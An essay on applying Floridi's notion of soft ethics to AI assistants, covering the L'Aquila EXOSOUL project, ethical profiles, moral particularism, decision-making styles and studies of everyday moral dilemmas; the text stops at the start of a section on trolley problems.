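# Soft ethics and AI assistants: learning how a person makes everyday ethical decisions, and adapting to it

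## Everyday choices that software makes for people

Soft ethics covers what a person or an organisation ought to do, or chooses to do on moral grounds, within what the law and binding rules already permit. The philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguished it from hard ethics, the moral rights and duties that shape or challenge the law. Since 2019, a group of computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists centred on L'Aquila, Italy, has built on his distinction in developing a proposal that software acting for a person should learn how that person settles small moral choices and then settle them the same way. When the group began, few people had software that could act for them in any general sense. AI assistants can now book, buy, reply and schedule, and they make small moral choices as they do so, whether or not anyone planned for them.

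Suppose a woman asks her assistant to book a flight. The ticket costs €100, and the last page before payment has a box she can tick to add a voluntary €5 contribution towards offsetting the trip's carbon emissions. The assistant can fill in nearly everything else on the form by itself. It can take her name and country from her account and the departure window from her calendar, and make a fair guess at her luggage from the length of the trip. But it can't work out from this information whether she would want to contribute. The law allows either choice, and hers depends on how much she cares about the climate, whether she believes that offsets work, how short of money she is this month, and probably on things she has never told anyone.

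The assistant cannot avoid the choice either. Leaving an empty box alone declines on her behalf, and if the airline has ticked the box in advance, leaving it alone means paying. An assistant told only to find the cheapest fare will presumably decline, and so make a moral choice on price alone. Paola Inverardi, a computer scientist in the L'Aquila group, makes the general point in *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* (2021) that where the user's soft ethics plays no part, the system follows hard ethics and, beyond that, its producer's defaults.

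The checkbox for a carbon contribution recurs in the group's papers. *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (2022) gives ticking it as an example of a moral preference. In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (2026), Donati, Gozzano and colleagues move the box to a site that sells train tickets. The site has to comply with data-protection law, and the traveller's own assistant selects the contribution for her.

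Donati and colleagues add other cases on a similar scale. Should an assistant switch off the ad blocker on an independent online newspaper, which probably needs the income, even if this reduces the reader's comfort and privacy? Should it lower the thermostat to save energy? Should it suggest ethically sourced goods over cheaper ones? Should it propose swapping the user's early electronic slot at a public office for the later slot of a tattooed man in a wheelchair? They deliberately chose decisions that ordinary people may face, because the literature on machine ethics has mostly dealt with autonomous weapons and with driverless cars that cannot avoid hitting someone.

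The queue is the most instructive of these examples because software can remove a choice altogether. In a room with paper tickets, anyone can give a lower number to an older woman who looks tired. Inverardi describes an electronic queue that serves people strictly in order of arrival, which its developer regards as fair, and that has no function for swapping places. No law forbids the swap, but people at the counter hear some version of "yes this could be possible, but the system does not allow it". She objects that digital systems have made many processes more rigid than the law required, in just the area where people used to act on their own moral views.

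For a single flight, the assistant should surely ask the user, which takes her only a few seconds. Asking works less well as a general policy. European law already requires websites to ask about cookies, the small files that let them track visitors, and Inverardi observes that the forms take so much time, even for an expert, that the choice is often reduced to accepting or not accepting. An assistant that asked about every moral choice would give the user back much of the work it was supposed to take over. The practical question is how much it can decide from what it already knows about her, and when it should ask.

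### What an assistant does, and how it comes to fit one user

At the end of 2026, "AI assistant" usually means a large language model with tools such as a web browser, a calendar, a mailbox and a way to pay. A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a given text in a fitting way. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The model produces a first step, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text. This cycle repeats until the task is complete or something blocks it.

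How much an assistant does unsupervised depends on the model's ability and on the permissions that the user and the provider have set. With enough access, it can compare fares, fill in the passenger form, move a clashing meeting and answer a routine message without anybody watching. A cautious setup requires the user's approval before the assistant pays or sends a message. This is more likely to catch a wrong date than to preserve her say over the carbon box. If she sees a total of €105 and approves it because it seems reasonable, the assistant has in effect already made the moral choice several steps earlier.

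Personalisation, i.e. changing an assistant's behaviour for one user, can happen in four ways.

The simplest way for a user to guide these choices is to write an instruction. She writes "pay carbon contributions up to €10", and the software gives the model that sentence at the start of each task. She knows exactly what she has asked for, but she has to anticipate the case, and this instruction doesn't help the software set the thermostat.

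Memory requires less effort from her. The assistant keeps notes from earlier sessions or searches old conversations for relevant passages, so it may find that she declined a contribution in March. But it may not find her reason. If she declined because that airline's scheme looked dubious, the assistant will draw the wrong conclusion from the note when a better scheme comes along.

A stored profile is a more orderly record, with ratings, categories or rules that a program can look up. The L'Aquila group wants to build ethical profiles, which are stored profiles that each describe one person's moral preferences. In principle, people could inspect their profiles, correct them and move them from one assistant to another.

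Further training changes the model itself, whereas instructions, memory and profiles change only the information available to it. Training on examples of the user's choices alters the model's internal numerical weights, or adds a small set of weights for that user alone. It could pick up regularities in her choices that she could not put into words. But one person's choices about carbon boxes will supply examples slowly, and she cannot easily read or amend what the model learns from them.

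### EXOSOUL

The L'Aquila proposal is older than assistants of this kind and came out of European data protection. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, called for an ethical approach to data protection in its 2015–2019 strategy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, followed in May 2018. In a 2019 article in Communications of the ACM, Inverardi credited Europe with leading on regulation, but warned that systems were increasingly making decisions "over and above their users or on behalf of them", with consequences well beyond privacy.

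*A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen's Ethics and Privacy* (Autili, Di Ruscio and colleagues, 2019) presents EXOSOUL, a research framework for building a "software exoskeleton", a layer of software between a person and the digital systems she deals with. The exoskeleton mediates each interaction and blocks or adapts those that are morally unacceptable by her own ethical and privacy preferences.

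EXOSOUL, which the University of L'Aquila funds, was meant to correct an imbalance between the people who use digital systems and the companies that produce them. The project's site describes this imbalance as a paradox, because official documents put human beings at the centre, yet people remain passive consumers, and producers keep both the power to protect their rights and the burden of doing so. In the project's view, new laws and codes of conduct do not change this much, since full adherence to them is very difficult or even impossible in practice, and they leave the initiative with the producers. The exoskeleton would give users an active role and so bring more "symmetry of power".

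Autili and colleagues named three research problems. The first was to define which ethical preferences are in scope and infer them from the citizen. The second was to create "active data", personal information that would carry its own rules about use and sharing and could destroy itself when its owner's preferences required it. The third was to automatically generate "ethical actuators", connecting components that enforce the preferences. In a car, such a component would sit between the decision-making program and the car's machinery and block any manoeuvre that the passenger's ethics ruled out.

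*The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems* describes two rented driverless cars, each with one passenger, approaching the last free space at a shopping centre. By default, the closer car takes it. The passenger in the car further away is in poor health and has allowed her software to disclose this. The passenger in the closer car is disposed to be generous towards people who are unwell, so his software lets her have the space. Neither passenger could have arranged this by accepting or refusing a set of terms. The example also shows why the group treats privacy as a part of ethics, because his software can act on his generosity only if she gives up some of her privacy.

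In slides for a talk in Pisa, Inverardi (2021) drew the architecture as a chain, with the user at one end, autonomous systems and their hard ethics at the other, and the exoskeleton with the user's soft ethics between them. The plan depends on the autonomous systems being open to this go-between, which is a weak point. The project expects its users to deal only with systems that accept their requirements, which would break the producers' monopoly. But that works only if enough people refuse all other systems, and a traveller cannot refuse the only airline on her route. The site also offers producers relief from liability, because responsibility would pass back to users according to their stated ethics. This fits poorly with the project's aim of strengthening users, who might gain a say over €5 but also take the blame for what the machine does.

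The later work mostly concerns how to obtain the preferences. *On the elicitation of privacy and ethics preferences of mobile users* (Scoccia and Inverardi, 2020) proposes a module for mobile devices that would infer a user's choices, then apply and enforce them in anything from tedious routine tasks to sensitive ethical decisions. *Exosoul* (Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues, 2022) outlines how such a system would work. A questionnaire gives each new user a default profile. When an ethical question arises on a website or in an app, a proxy program summarizes it and passes it to an inference engine, which consults the profile. The proxy then fills in the form or acts on the engine's answer. The user confirms the choices, and her feedback gradually adapts the profile to her. In the flight example, the proxy would prepare an answer to the carbon box, and she would still approve it.

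*Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024), a research roadmap, describes the same approach as "personalized software connectors" that reflect the user's moral values, and reports applications to privacy profiles and more general ethical profiles. The exoskeleton is not yet finished. Donati and colleagues present a formal model of moral preferences in their 2026 paper, but list the software profile itself as future work.

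General-purpose assistants now provide some of the missing technology. An assistant that can operate an ordinary web page needs no special interface from the airline, which eases the problem of producers who will not cooperate. It does less to correct the imbalance of power between users and producers. Donati and colleagues have in mind either third-party software that the user chooses and trusts or software of her own, whereas a commercial assistant belongs to a company with interests in what she buys and how long she stays. If that company also holds her ethical profile, she has a go-between but also another powerful producer to deal with.

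### Moral theories and the questions that remain

According to Exosoul's project description, nobody applies moral categories separately, and in everyday moral decisions people constantly move between considering norms, weighing consequences and evaluating virtues. Each of these corresponds to a family of moral theories.

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. In utilitarianism, its best-known form, what matters is the well-being of everyone affected, and each person's well-being counts equally.

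Deontology holds that good results alone cannot override certain duties and prohibitions. Breaking a promise, for example, may be wrong even when it would do slightly more good than keeping it.

In virtue ethics, the right act is roughly the one that a person with virtues such as honesty and generosity would choose in the circumstances. Working out which act that is takes practical judgement more than a formula.

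An assistant might try to learn what ethical theory the woman with the €100 ticket holds, or keep a record of what she pays and declines. Or it might try to learn her decision-making style, meaning which considerations she attends to, how much each weighs with her and how she combines them. People can make the same choice for different reasons. Two people might both decline the €5 offset, one because she is short of money and the other because she is convinced that offsets are a fraud, and they could well disagree about the thermostat.

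Whether software can learn how a person makes these choices, by watching or by asking a tolerable number of questions, is a separate and largely empirical question. A person may answer a questionnaire one way and choose differently at the end of a long day. The L'Aquila group abandoned its first questionnaire, which drew on personality scales, mainly because the results predicted behaviour poorly (Alfieri, Donati and colleagues, 2023, *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*).

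Even if an assistant can adapt to her, whether it should may depend on what it is doing. When it pays or keeps her €5 as she would have done, it is making a choice she delegated, within the law and at her own expense. It is much less clear that the assistant should also adjust its moral stance, the judgements it gives as its own, so that she gets her own opinion back when she asks whether the contribution is worth paying.

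## What soft ethics means

Floridi coined the term with companies and governments in mind, and the cases that concerned him were quite different from a €5 checkbox. In early 2018, a few months before the GDPR took effect, policy-makers and business leaders kept asking why they should bother with ethics if they already complied with the law. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) answered by comparing the law to the rules of a game. The rules determine which moves are legal, but a player who knows only the rules can still play badly. Choosing well among legal options, he argued, depends partly on good management and partly on ethics.

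He then divided ethics according to its relation to the law. Hard ethics is moral reasoning about what the law should be, and it helps people make new laws or challenge existing ones. For example, it helped bring down apartheid legislation in South Africa and supported the Icelandic law requiring employers to prove that they pay women and men equally. Hard ethics can therefore require something that the law forbids. In a longer article that October, Floridi called this the Rosa Parks Principle, after the black American woman who broke segregation rules by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger.

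Soft ethics deals with the same values, rights and duties as hard ethics, but it accepts the existing law and asks what an agent ought to do over and above it. Floridi's shorthand for this is "ought implies may", meaning that soft ethics can require an act only if the law permits it. Hard ethics might still require an act that the law forbids. The reverse doesn't hold, because the law permits many shabby acts that soft ethics would rule out.

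In a follow-up the same year, Floridi loosened the formula slightly, so that "ought" need only imply the absence of a "may not". The change matters because hardly any law expressly permits giving a tired stranger your place in a queue, so on the strict reading this kindness might not count as soft ethics. On the looser reading it does, along with most of what an assistant is likely to handle.

Both kinds of ethics also assume that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Floridi draws the space of soft ethics as a trapezoid with no top, because there is no upper limit to the good an agent can do. The base stands for what is feasible, and it grows as technology improves. An assistant that can compare twenty carbon schemes in a few seconds lengthens the base for the woman buying a plane ticket, who would never have done this herself for €5. Legal compliance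 forms one side and human rights the other, so a legal act can still fall outside the space if it violates human rights.

The distinction is less tidy in practice than in the drawing, as Floridi acknowledges. He tests it on the GDPR, which has 99 binding articles and 173 non-binding recitals that explain the reasons for them. Hard ethics helped shape both, and soft ethics then helps people interpret the recitals and, through them, the articles. But if soft ethics helps to interpret the law, it also helps to settle what compliance requires, so it can't begin only after compliance is complete. Floridi compares his position to that of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that judges rely on the principles when the rules give no clear answer. Where the law is unclear, an AI assistant would likewise be unable to finish checking the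 law before turning to ethics.

Floridi claims that soft ethics gives organisations a "dual advantage". It helps them spot uses of technology that the public would welcome, which they might otherwise miss or avoid out of caution. It also helps them avoid conduct that the public will reject even if it is legal. His example of a damaging mistake is the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited the data of Facebook users. He adds that the advantage depends on public trust and clear responsibilities, and that organisations have to pay for openness and for ways to let people contest their decisions, an expense he considers worthwhile.

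This argument appeals to self-interest, so even a company with no moral concerns could accept it. It also barely applies to private individuals, since the woman with the €100 ticket won't face a boycott if she leaves the box empty. If her soft ethics deserves an assistant's attention, it must be for some reason other than the dual advantage.

### From organisations to individuals

In the February article, Floridi lists companies, governments and other organisations as agents that soft ethics can help. His two later versions add individuals, but most of the discussion still concerns organisations.

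Alfieri and colleagues change the meaning of both of Floridi's terms. They use "soft ethics" for individual "preferences, aspirations, and desires" and the behaviour that results from them, and "hard ethics" for compliance with laws, norms and commonly accepted ways of behaving. The second change may be the larger one. Floridi's model of hard ethics is Rosa Parks, who violated hard ethics if the term means compliance. Alfieri and colleagues also quote Floridi's own definition later in the paper, so they work with two meanings of the term. The editor's introduction to a symposium on the website Syndicate about Floridi's 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* also explains hard ethics as the laws we must obey. With that meaning, neither term covers moral criticism of the law, which was half the point of the distinction.

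Donati and colleagues stay closer to Floridi's original definition, which they quote, but say they understand soft ethics more broadly. For them it covers what is morally good or desirable and also "the space of freedom" that the law and hard ethics leave open, where people, institutions and cultures can follow their own priorities. In their train-ticket example, the website handles hard ethics and the traveller's assistant handles soft ethics.

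The division is harder to make in another of their examples, a care robot that looks after several patients. They expect the robot to follow hard ethics by guaranteeing every patient's safety, and to adapt to each patient's soft ethics, for instance by not forcing a patient to take a pill if this would injure her dignity. But a patient's right to refuse a pill looks like more than a personal preference. Alexander Kriebitz and Christoph Lütge, who write on business ethics, also discuss care robots in the Syndicate symposium, and they treat a lack of consent as a hard boundary. Their view seems safer, because a designer who treats consent as soft ethics makes it a setting with a default, and that default may be wrong for a patient who has never been asked.

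### Ethics or preference

Floridi defines soft ethics by what an agent ought to do, which can differ from what the agent wants. Suppose the woman with the ticket believes she ought to pay for her emissions but nearly always leaves the box unticked, because the total has risen by the last page. A list of her preferences would show that she doesn't pay, but not that she thinks she should.

Donati and colleagues call their approach descriptive. They want to understand how people's moral decisions vary with their dispositions and circumstances, and they do not judge those decisions. Alfieri and colleagues go further, saying they do not believe there is a right way to behave for a population whose members have different desires and inclinations. If so, it is hard to see why these decisions should be called ethics and not just preferences.

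The tattooed man in a wheelchair would benefit from an earlier slot at the public office. A user might gladly swap with anyone else in a wheelchair but refuse him because she dislikes tattoos. Presumably no law obliges her to swap. By Floridi's definition, she has probably fallen short of soft ethics, since she ought to have treated him like anyone else. By Alfieri and colleagues' definition, her refusal expresses her soft ethics, and the assistant should take note of it.

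The L'Aquila group can answer much of this. Alfieri and colleagues say that a preference does not justify the behaviour that follows from it. They also ask people to account for their choices, for instance by rating how much the consequences for others mattered. Someone who says they stopped to help a clerk because a crowd was waiting has given a moral reason, whereas people don't give moral reasons for preferring a window seat.

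Many moral duties also leave room for choice. Perhaps everyone who can afford it ought to give something to good causes, but it doesn't follow that this woman ought to give to the airline's offset scheme rather than a food bank. What she ought to do with her €5 may depend partly on the causes she has already committed to. If so, a record of her choices is evidence about her ethics, and nobody needs to settle which moral theory is true before using it.

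Finally, the "ought" may apply to the software. An assistant ought to respect its user's choices within the law, even when they conflict with its values or its producer's. Donati and colleagues compare this to a free press, which they value regardless of what newspapers print.

The comparison with the press is a good argument for serving users without judging them, but it doesn't make every preference a moral one. Taken literally, the "space of freedom" within the law would include choosing the window seat, so moral choices have to be distinguished from the rest. Alfieri and colleagues do this by selecting situations they judge to be "morally loaded", which is itself a moral judgement, even if they make none about the answers.

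A narrower definition would avoid most of these problems by counting a choice as part of a person's soft ethics only if she makes it for reasons she would herself call moral. This excludes the window seat, and probably also the refusal to swap with a tattooed man, unless the user would defend her dislike as a moral principle. It does not settle the case of the empty carbon box, where the user's behaviour conflicts with her moral beliefs. An assistant could follow her behaviour and save her money, or follow her beliefs and spend it, and either could count as acting on her preferences.

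### Fruit, wallets and exam grades

Some of the situations in EXOSOUL's questionnaire fit the definition of soft ethics well. In one, a Wikipedia reader decides whether to donate when the site asks for a small amount. In another, the queuing machine at a post office breaks down, and someone who is leaving decides whether to stay and help the clerk. The law presumably doesn't govern either choice.

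Other scenarios fit badly. In one, Alfieri and colleagues ask whether the respondent would go into a private park and steal ripe fruit from the trees if the gate were open and nobody were around. In another, they ask whether she would take a wallet she finds, containing €1,000 and no identification, to the nearby police station. In a third, she learns of a way to change her college exam grades online and is fairly sure that she won't get caught, and they ask whether she would raise them a bit.

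Each of these may be illegal, though the details vary by country. Taking fruit from private land without permission looks like theft, as the questionnaire's own verb suggests. Many legal systems place duties on people who find lost property, so keeping the wallet may also be an offence. Changing exam grades would surely break the college's rules and could well be a crime.

If taking the fruit is illegal, it falls outside soft ethics, because "ought implies may." It isn't hard ethics in Floridi's sense either, because a visitor who takes it is breaking property law without trying to reform it. Leaving the fruit alone also reveals little about her soft ethics, since she may only be complying with the law, and soft ethics concerns what she does beyond that.

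Donati and colleagues reuse the fruit scenario but replace "steal some" with "grab one". They explain in a footnote that the original verb was perhaps unfortunate, since the act poses no danger to society, and that many communities accept it, given the open gate and the amount of fruit. These are fair points about how serious the act is, but a gentler verb does not make it legal, and their formal description of the scene still lists the park as private property. Local custom might change the act's legal status in some places, but the scenario would then have to name the place.

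There is still a reasonable case for asking the question. Alfieri and colleagues designed the fruit scenario to show how much people respect the law, which would be hard to do without a law to break. A person's regard for rules may well help predict what she does in cases that the law leaves open. Donati and colleagues add that recording a preference does not mean endorsing it or acting on it, and they expect working systems to have fixed limits that block unlawful conduct.

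This justifies including such scenarios in a study of moral attitudes, but it is a less convincing reason to put the answers into an ethical profile. In their worked example, Donati and colleagues assign a respondent who would take the fruit a disposition that software could later apply in similar situations. A limit on unlawful acts would stop the assistant from stealing, but the same disposition could still influence a lawful choice, such as whether to keep blocking a small newspaper's advertisements. It would be cleaner to treat the answers about fruit, wallets and grades as a measure of the user's attitude to rules, and to build her soft ethics from cases where she is free to choose either way.

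### Borders and unjust laws

The scope of a traveller's soft ethics can shrink or grow when she crosses a border, even if her values stay the same. Suppose she flies from a country where the carbon contribution is voluntary to one where the government adds it to every fare. She cares about the climate as much as before, but she no longer chooses whether to pay. Donati and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which stricter laws leave less room for soft ethics.

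The reverse case is more troubling. Suppose she gives €5 a month to an independent newspaper and travels to a country that forbids such donations. Her reasons for giving are as good as they were at home. Under Floridi's formula, though, the donation no longer falls within soft ethics, and an assistant confined to soft ethics should cancel it. The assistant would also have to work out which law applies, since her home, her current location and the newspaper's office may be in different countries.

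In one of his replies in the Syndicate symposium, Floridi says that soft ethics can help apply universal human rights in ways that respect local contexts and values. This is useful for differences of custom, but not when the local law is the problem. For that, he relies on his 2018 condition that the law must already be decent. He wrote that it would be a mistake to argue for soft ethics as the basis for a normative framework where governments and companies disregard human rights.

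Floridi's view of which countries pass this test changed during the year. In February, he named China, North Korea and Russia as places where human rights are disregarded, and added the United States as a place where people needed hard ethics to change the current regulation. He thought soft ethics could really be exercised only within the EU. In October, he named the same first three countries but treated the American case more narrowly, as a dispute over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all legal traffic alike. He also used an example from inside the EU, Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum, to show that hard ethics may still be necessary in countries that respect human rights. So the condition seems to apply to particular laws as well as to whole countries.

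The condition makes good sense for a company, which shouldn't be able to praise its own ethics for doing slightly more than a repressive government demands. It sounds odd when applied to private people, because it implies that a woman in Russia who gives up her place in a queue out of kindness has no soft ethics, simply because of where she lives. It is more plausible to say that under a bad government, obeying the law and being generous within it may not be enough to act well.

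A seat-booking assistant that served only Rosa Parks's soft ethics would have given her bus seat to the white passenger, because the law required it. Donati and colleagues accept that what their approach can offer users depends on the quality of the laws. But the fixed limits that they expect to block unlawful preferences would uphold an unjust law as well as a just one. A designer could soften this by having the assistant leave the choice to the user, who could then disobey the law by herself, but she would still lose its help just when the moral stakes were highest.

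### Voluntary gestures

Another weakness of soft ethics comes from its origin in corporate life. Since the law does not require it, a company can decide for itself what counts as going beyond the law, do something cheap and visible, and call it ethics. The usual term is "bluewashing", by analogy with the greenwashing of environmental records.

Floridi's original account gives the critics some support. The dual advantage is a business case, and a company that acts only on a business case may stop when the costs rise. His definition also mentions self-regulation, but the wording is so loose that self-regulation could be an example of either soft ethics or a way to bypass the law. Donati and colleagues read it as an example of soft ethics, as do Kriebitz and Lütge. In the October article, Floridi also approved of a House of Lords report on AI and concluded from it that fostering an ethical approach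 within current legislation may be preferable to promoting new laws. He noted that the "Data Science Ethical Framework", which he had worked on for the British government, contained many recommendations that were only sensible management and had nothing to do with ethics. A company could easily present management advice as ethics with worse motives.

Floridi himself soon warned about the problem. In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, Floridi (2019) listed bluewashing among five risks of being unethical, along with "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks the principles that suit what it already does. He was much harsher in *The End of an Era* (Floridi, 2021), where he wrote that the industry had responded to the ethical challenges of AI with hundreds of codes, guidelines and manifestos that showed the "embarrassing vacuity" of self-regulation, and that the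 impression of bluewashing was strong and widespread. He called Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020, an anachronism. He argued that self-regulation had failed to make a significant difference, and that legislation had meanwhile caught up or soon would.

This concession leaves Floridi's definition of soft ethics intact, but it weakens the case for his 2018 optimism about choosing ethics over new laws. Codes of conduct that stand in for adequate law cannot be post-compliance ethics, because there is too little to comply with. Floridi makes a similar point in the Syndicate symposium: the distinction becomes helpful only once laws are in place, and even acceptable and comprehensive legislation leaves plenty of room for people to do better.

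The symposium also includes suggestions for making soft ethics depend less on how a company judges itself. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar, points out that Floridi loosely modelled his distinction between hard and soft ethics on the one between hard and soft law, but said little about soft law. The term covers guidelines, recommendations and opinions from public authorities, which complement legislation but are not binding as statutes are. These could provide an external standard for judging a company's claim to exceed its legal duties. Pagallo adds that compliance comes in degrees, from average to full. This weakens the idea that an organisation first finishes complying and then moves on to ethics, and it gives a company that barely satisfies the law less reason to boast about its voluntary efforts. Floridi welcomes the analysis and agrees that the soft and hard forms of both law and ethics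 complement each other.

Kriebitz and Lütge object to treating ethics as merely post-compliance. They argue that ethics is necessary before compliance, to identify what is morally at stake in an AI system, and during compliance, because even when a law refers to risks to fundamental rights, companies must still choose the right precautions. Floridi agrees that ethics as a whole is more than post-compliance, and uses the term only for soft ethics.

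When soft ethics is applied to individuals instead of organisations, there is less temptation to misrepresent one's ethics, since a user gains little by deceiving her own assistant about her morals. But the company that provides the assistant still has a reputation to protect. It could give her ethical settings for things like carbon contributions and fair-trade coffee, and advertise this as responsible AI, while handling her data no better than the law requires.

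## Everyday moral judgement compared with moral theory

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Its defenders claim that it is correct for everyone, state its principles so that critics can test them, and treat any contradiction as a fault to fix. If a utilitarian concludes that the woman with the €100 ticket should give her €5 to whichever charity would do the most good with it, he thinks anyone else in her position should do the same.

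Her own way of deciding may meet none of these standards. Perhaps she ticks the carbon box because she feels bad about flying twice in a month, she ticked it last time, her sister works on climate policy, and the box is right there on the page. She could not list all of these reasons if asked. Next month she might leave the box empty and not feel that she had contradicted herself. Duty, habit, relationships and convenience all influence her decision, and she would call only some of them moral reasons.

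To choose as she would, an assistant has to predict what this mixture will lead her to do. The correct moral theory, if anyone had it, would only tell the assistant what she ought to do, which could be different.

### Moral particularism

Philosophers disagree about whether deciding without principles, as she does, is a defect. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, thinks it is not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he describes the boldest form of the view as the claim that there are no defensible moral principles. A more cautious form allows that there may be some, but denies that sound moral thinking depends on them.

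His main argument is the "holism of reasons", the view that a consideration that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that meddles in private life. Wiping the sweat from a man's brow is considerate, but this is no reason to do it if he is sweating because he is torturing someone.

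Dancy's view goes further than saying that principles have exceptions. In 1930, W. D. Ross held that duties such as keeping promises and not causing harm can outweigh one another, but that each always counts for something. Dancy denies that they always count, and asks what becomes of the duty to keep promises if someone has promised not to keep their next three.

The two views suggest different ways for an assistant to use a person's past decisions. If Ross is right, a consideration that mattered in March still matters in June, and the assistant only needs to learn how much it weighs against the others. Dancy thinks a good judge learns from experience what to look for in a new case, but that experience doesn't determine the answer. On his view, an assistant with a note that the woman declined a contribution in March should check whether the circumstances that mattered then are present now.

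One reply from generalists, who believe that morality depends on principles, is to build the exceptions into the principle, so that a promise binds if it was made freely and was not a promise to do something immoral. Dancy answers that these extra conditions are not reasons to keep the promise, and that nobody has shown why a reason should need such a guarantee. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that reasons could vary with context and still follow rules that someone could write down.

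Another reply, from the philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, is that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless a limited number of considerations mattered in regular ways, even if the person judging can't state the regularities. Similarly, speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule it breaks. Generalists can also accept that people shouldn't consult a theory when they make everyday decisions. Many utilitarians, for example, use their principle to explain why acts are right, but recommend simpler rules of thumb for daily use.

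Generalists also worry about special pleading. The woman can always find some difference between this flight and the last one that excuses her from paying, and a principle would make this harder. Dancy accepts that the worry is genuine.

I doubt that engineers need to wait for this dispute to be settled, because it is about morality and they have to predict a person's choices. Her choices could be regular from habit even if particularism is true, or erratic even if valid moral principles exist. But particularism suggests a useful precaution. Before an assistant treats two conflicting choices as noise, it should look for a difference between the cases that she would consider relevant.

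### Decision-making style

A person's decision-making style includes what she notices, how she weighs and combines those considerations, and when she stops to deliberate.

Small choices depend most on what a person notices, because a consideration she misses can't affect her decision. A traveller in a hurry may not see the carbon-offset box, or may see it as another attempt to sell her something.

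People can combine considerations in at least three ways. In a trade-off, enough of one thing makes up for a lack of another, so a large benefit to the climate can justify a high price. Under strict priority, a person ranks her considerations and turns to a lower one only when the higher ones don't settle the choice. With a threshold, a consideration has no influence until it reaches a certain level. For example, someone might ignore prices below €10 but think hard about higher ones.

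Suppose two travellers, Marta and Jonas, both pay the €5 contribution. Marta makes a trade-off. She would pay up to €40 to keep a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air, her flight emits about a quarter of a tonne, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that the scheme works. The contribution is worth €40 × 0.25 × 0.8 = €8 to her, more than the €5 it costs. Jonas pays without calculating, because he believes people should clean up their own mess and gives this strict priority over saving money.

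Marta and Jonas have identical payment records, but they would respond differently to small changes in the offer. If the airline raised the contribution to €12, Marta would stop paying and Jonas would continue. If it instead let passengers offset a stranger's flight for €5, Marta would pay, because a tonne of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it. Jonas would decline, because he didn't cause those emissions. An assistant that had learned only that they pay for carbon would mispredict one of their choices in each case.

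They may also differ in when they want to think. Marta redoes her sum whenever the price changes. Jonas ticks the box out of habit and only stops to think if the whole trip costs more than €150. If the fare is €148, adding €5 would take the trip over that limit, so his assistant should ask him first, even though it has seen him pay twenty times.

### What people's moral life consists of

A carbon box is a convenient example, but it may not be typical of the moral choices people face. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signalled them on their phones five times a day for three days. Each time, participants reported whether they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. They described such an act in 28.9% of 13,240 reports (15.3% moral and 13.6%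 immoral).

About half of these events concerned care or harm. Fairness accounted for 13.9%, honesty for 12.8% and loyalty for only 4.8%. Participants who had done something good earlier in the day were more likely than average to report doing something bad later on. Psychologists call this moral licensing. It is an example of how far everyday morality can be from theory, since no standard moral theory treats a good deed as permission for a later bad one.

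The study shows how often moral events occur but gives less information about the choices people find difficult. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) studied these choices in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, using posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask others to judge their conduct. They identified 29 types of dilemma, had people label 5,090 posts, and trained software on these labels to classify 369,161 posts. A post could belong to several types.

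Many of the dilemmas arose from what people in a relationship expect of each other. In 44.2% of posts, someone may have done something that the other person disapproved of, and in 24.0% someone may have failed to do what the other person wanted. Possible overreactions appeared in 35.7% of posts, unintended harm in 22.9% and broken promises in 9.0%. The forum's readers were most lenient about failures to do what someone wanted. In those cases, 23.6% of verdicts went against the person who had failed, compared with 45.3% for cheating. People who post therefore seem to worry a lot about letting others down, even though readers mostly forgive it.

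Over 80% of the posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, and the kind of dilemma varied with how close that relationship was. Questions about correct procedure were more common between people who were not close, and the post that best matched this type was about skipping a queue. The L'Aquila group's electronic queue is therefore a realistic case, but it involves strangers. An assistant that answers messages and moves appointments will deal with users' mothers, partners and managers. Declining a dinner invitation for a user may matter more to her than a year of decisions about carbon boxes.

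Reddit's users are young, and the forum's name encourages people to judge character as much as acts. Yudkin and colleagues therefore asked a sample of 510 people, chosen to match the US census, to describe an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. The types of dilemma common on the forum were mostly common in this sample too (a correlation of 0.73), although here unintended harm was the most common.

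People also disagree about such cases. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports that opinions were often divided in *Scruples*, an earlier collection of 32,000 dilemmas and 625,000 judgements from the forum. This disagreement supports learning from the individual user, since a model of the average person would often be wrong about her.

Both methods miss choices that nobody recognised as moral. Hofmann's participants reported only what struck them as right or wrong, and people post on the forum only when they are in doubt. Someone who skips past a pre-ticked box appears in neither dataset, yet an assistant will be handling defaults of this kind.

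### Trolleys and the Moral Machine

Research on machine ethics has often started from more dramatic cases. In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced, a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment from MIT, a driverless car's brakes fail and respondents decide whether it should swerve or continue, knowing who will die in each case. The possible victims differ in features such as age, sex and social status, and some are animals.

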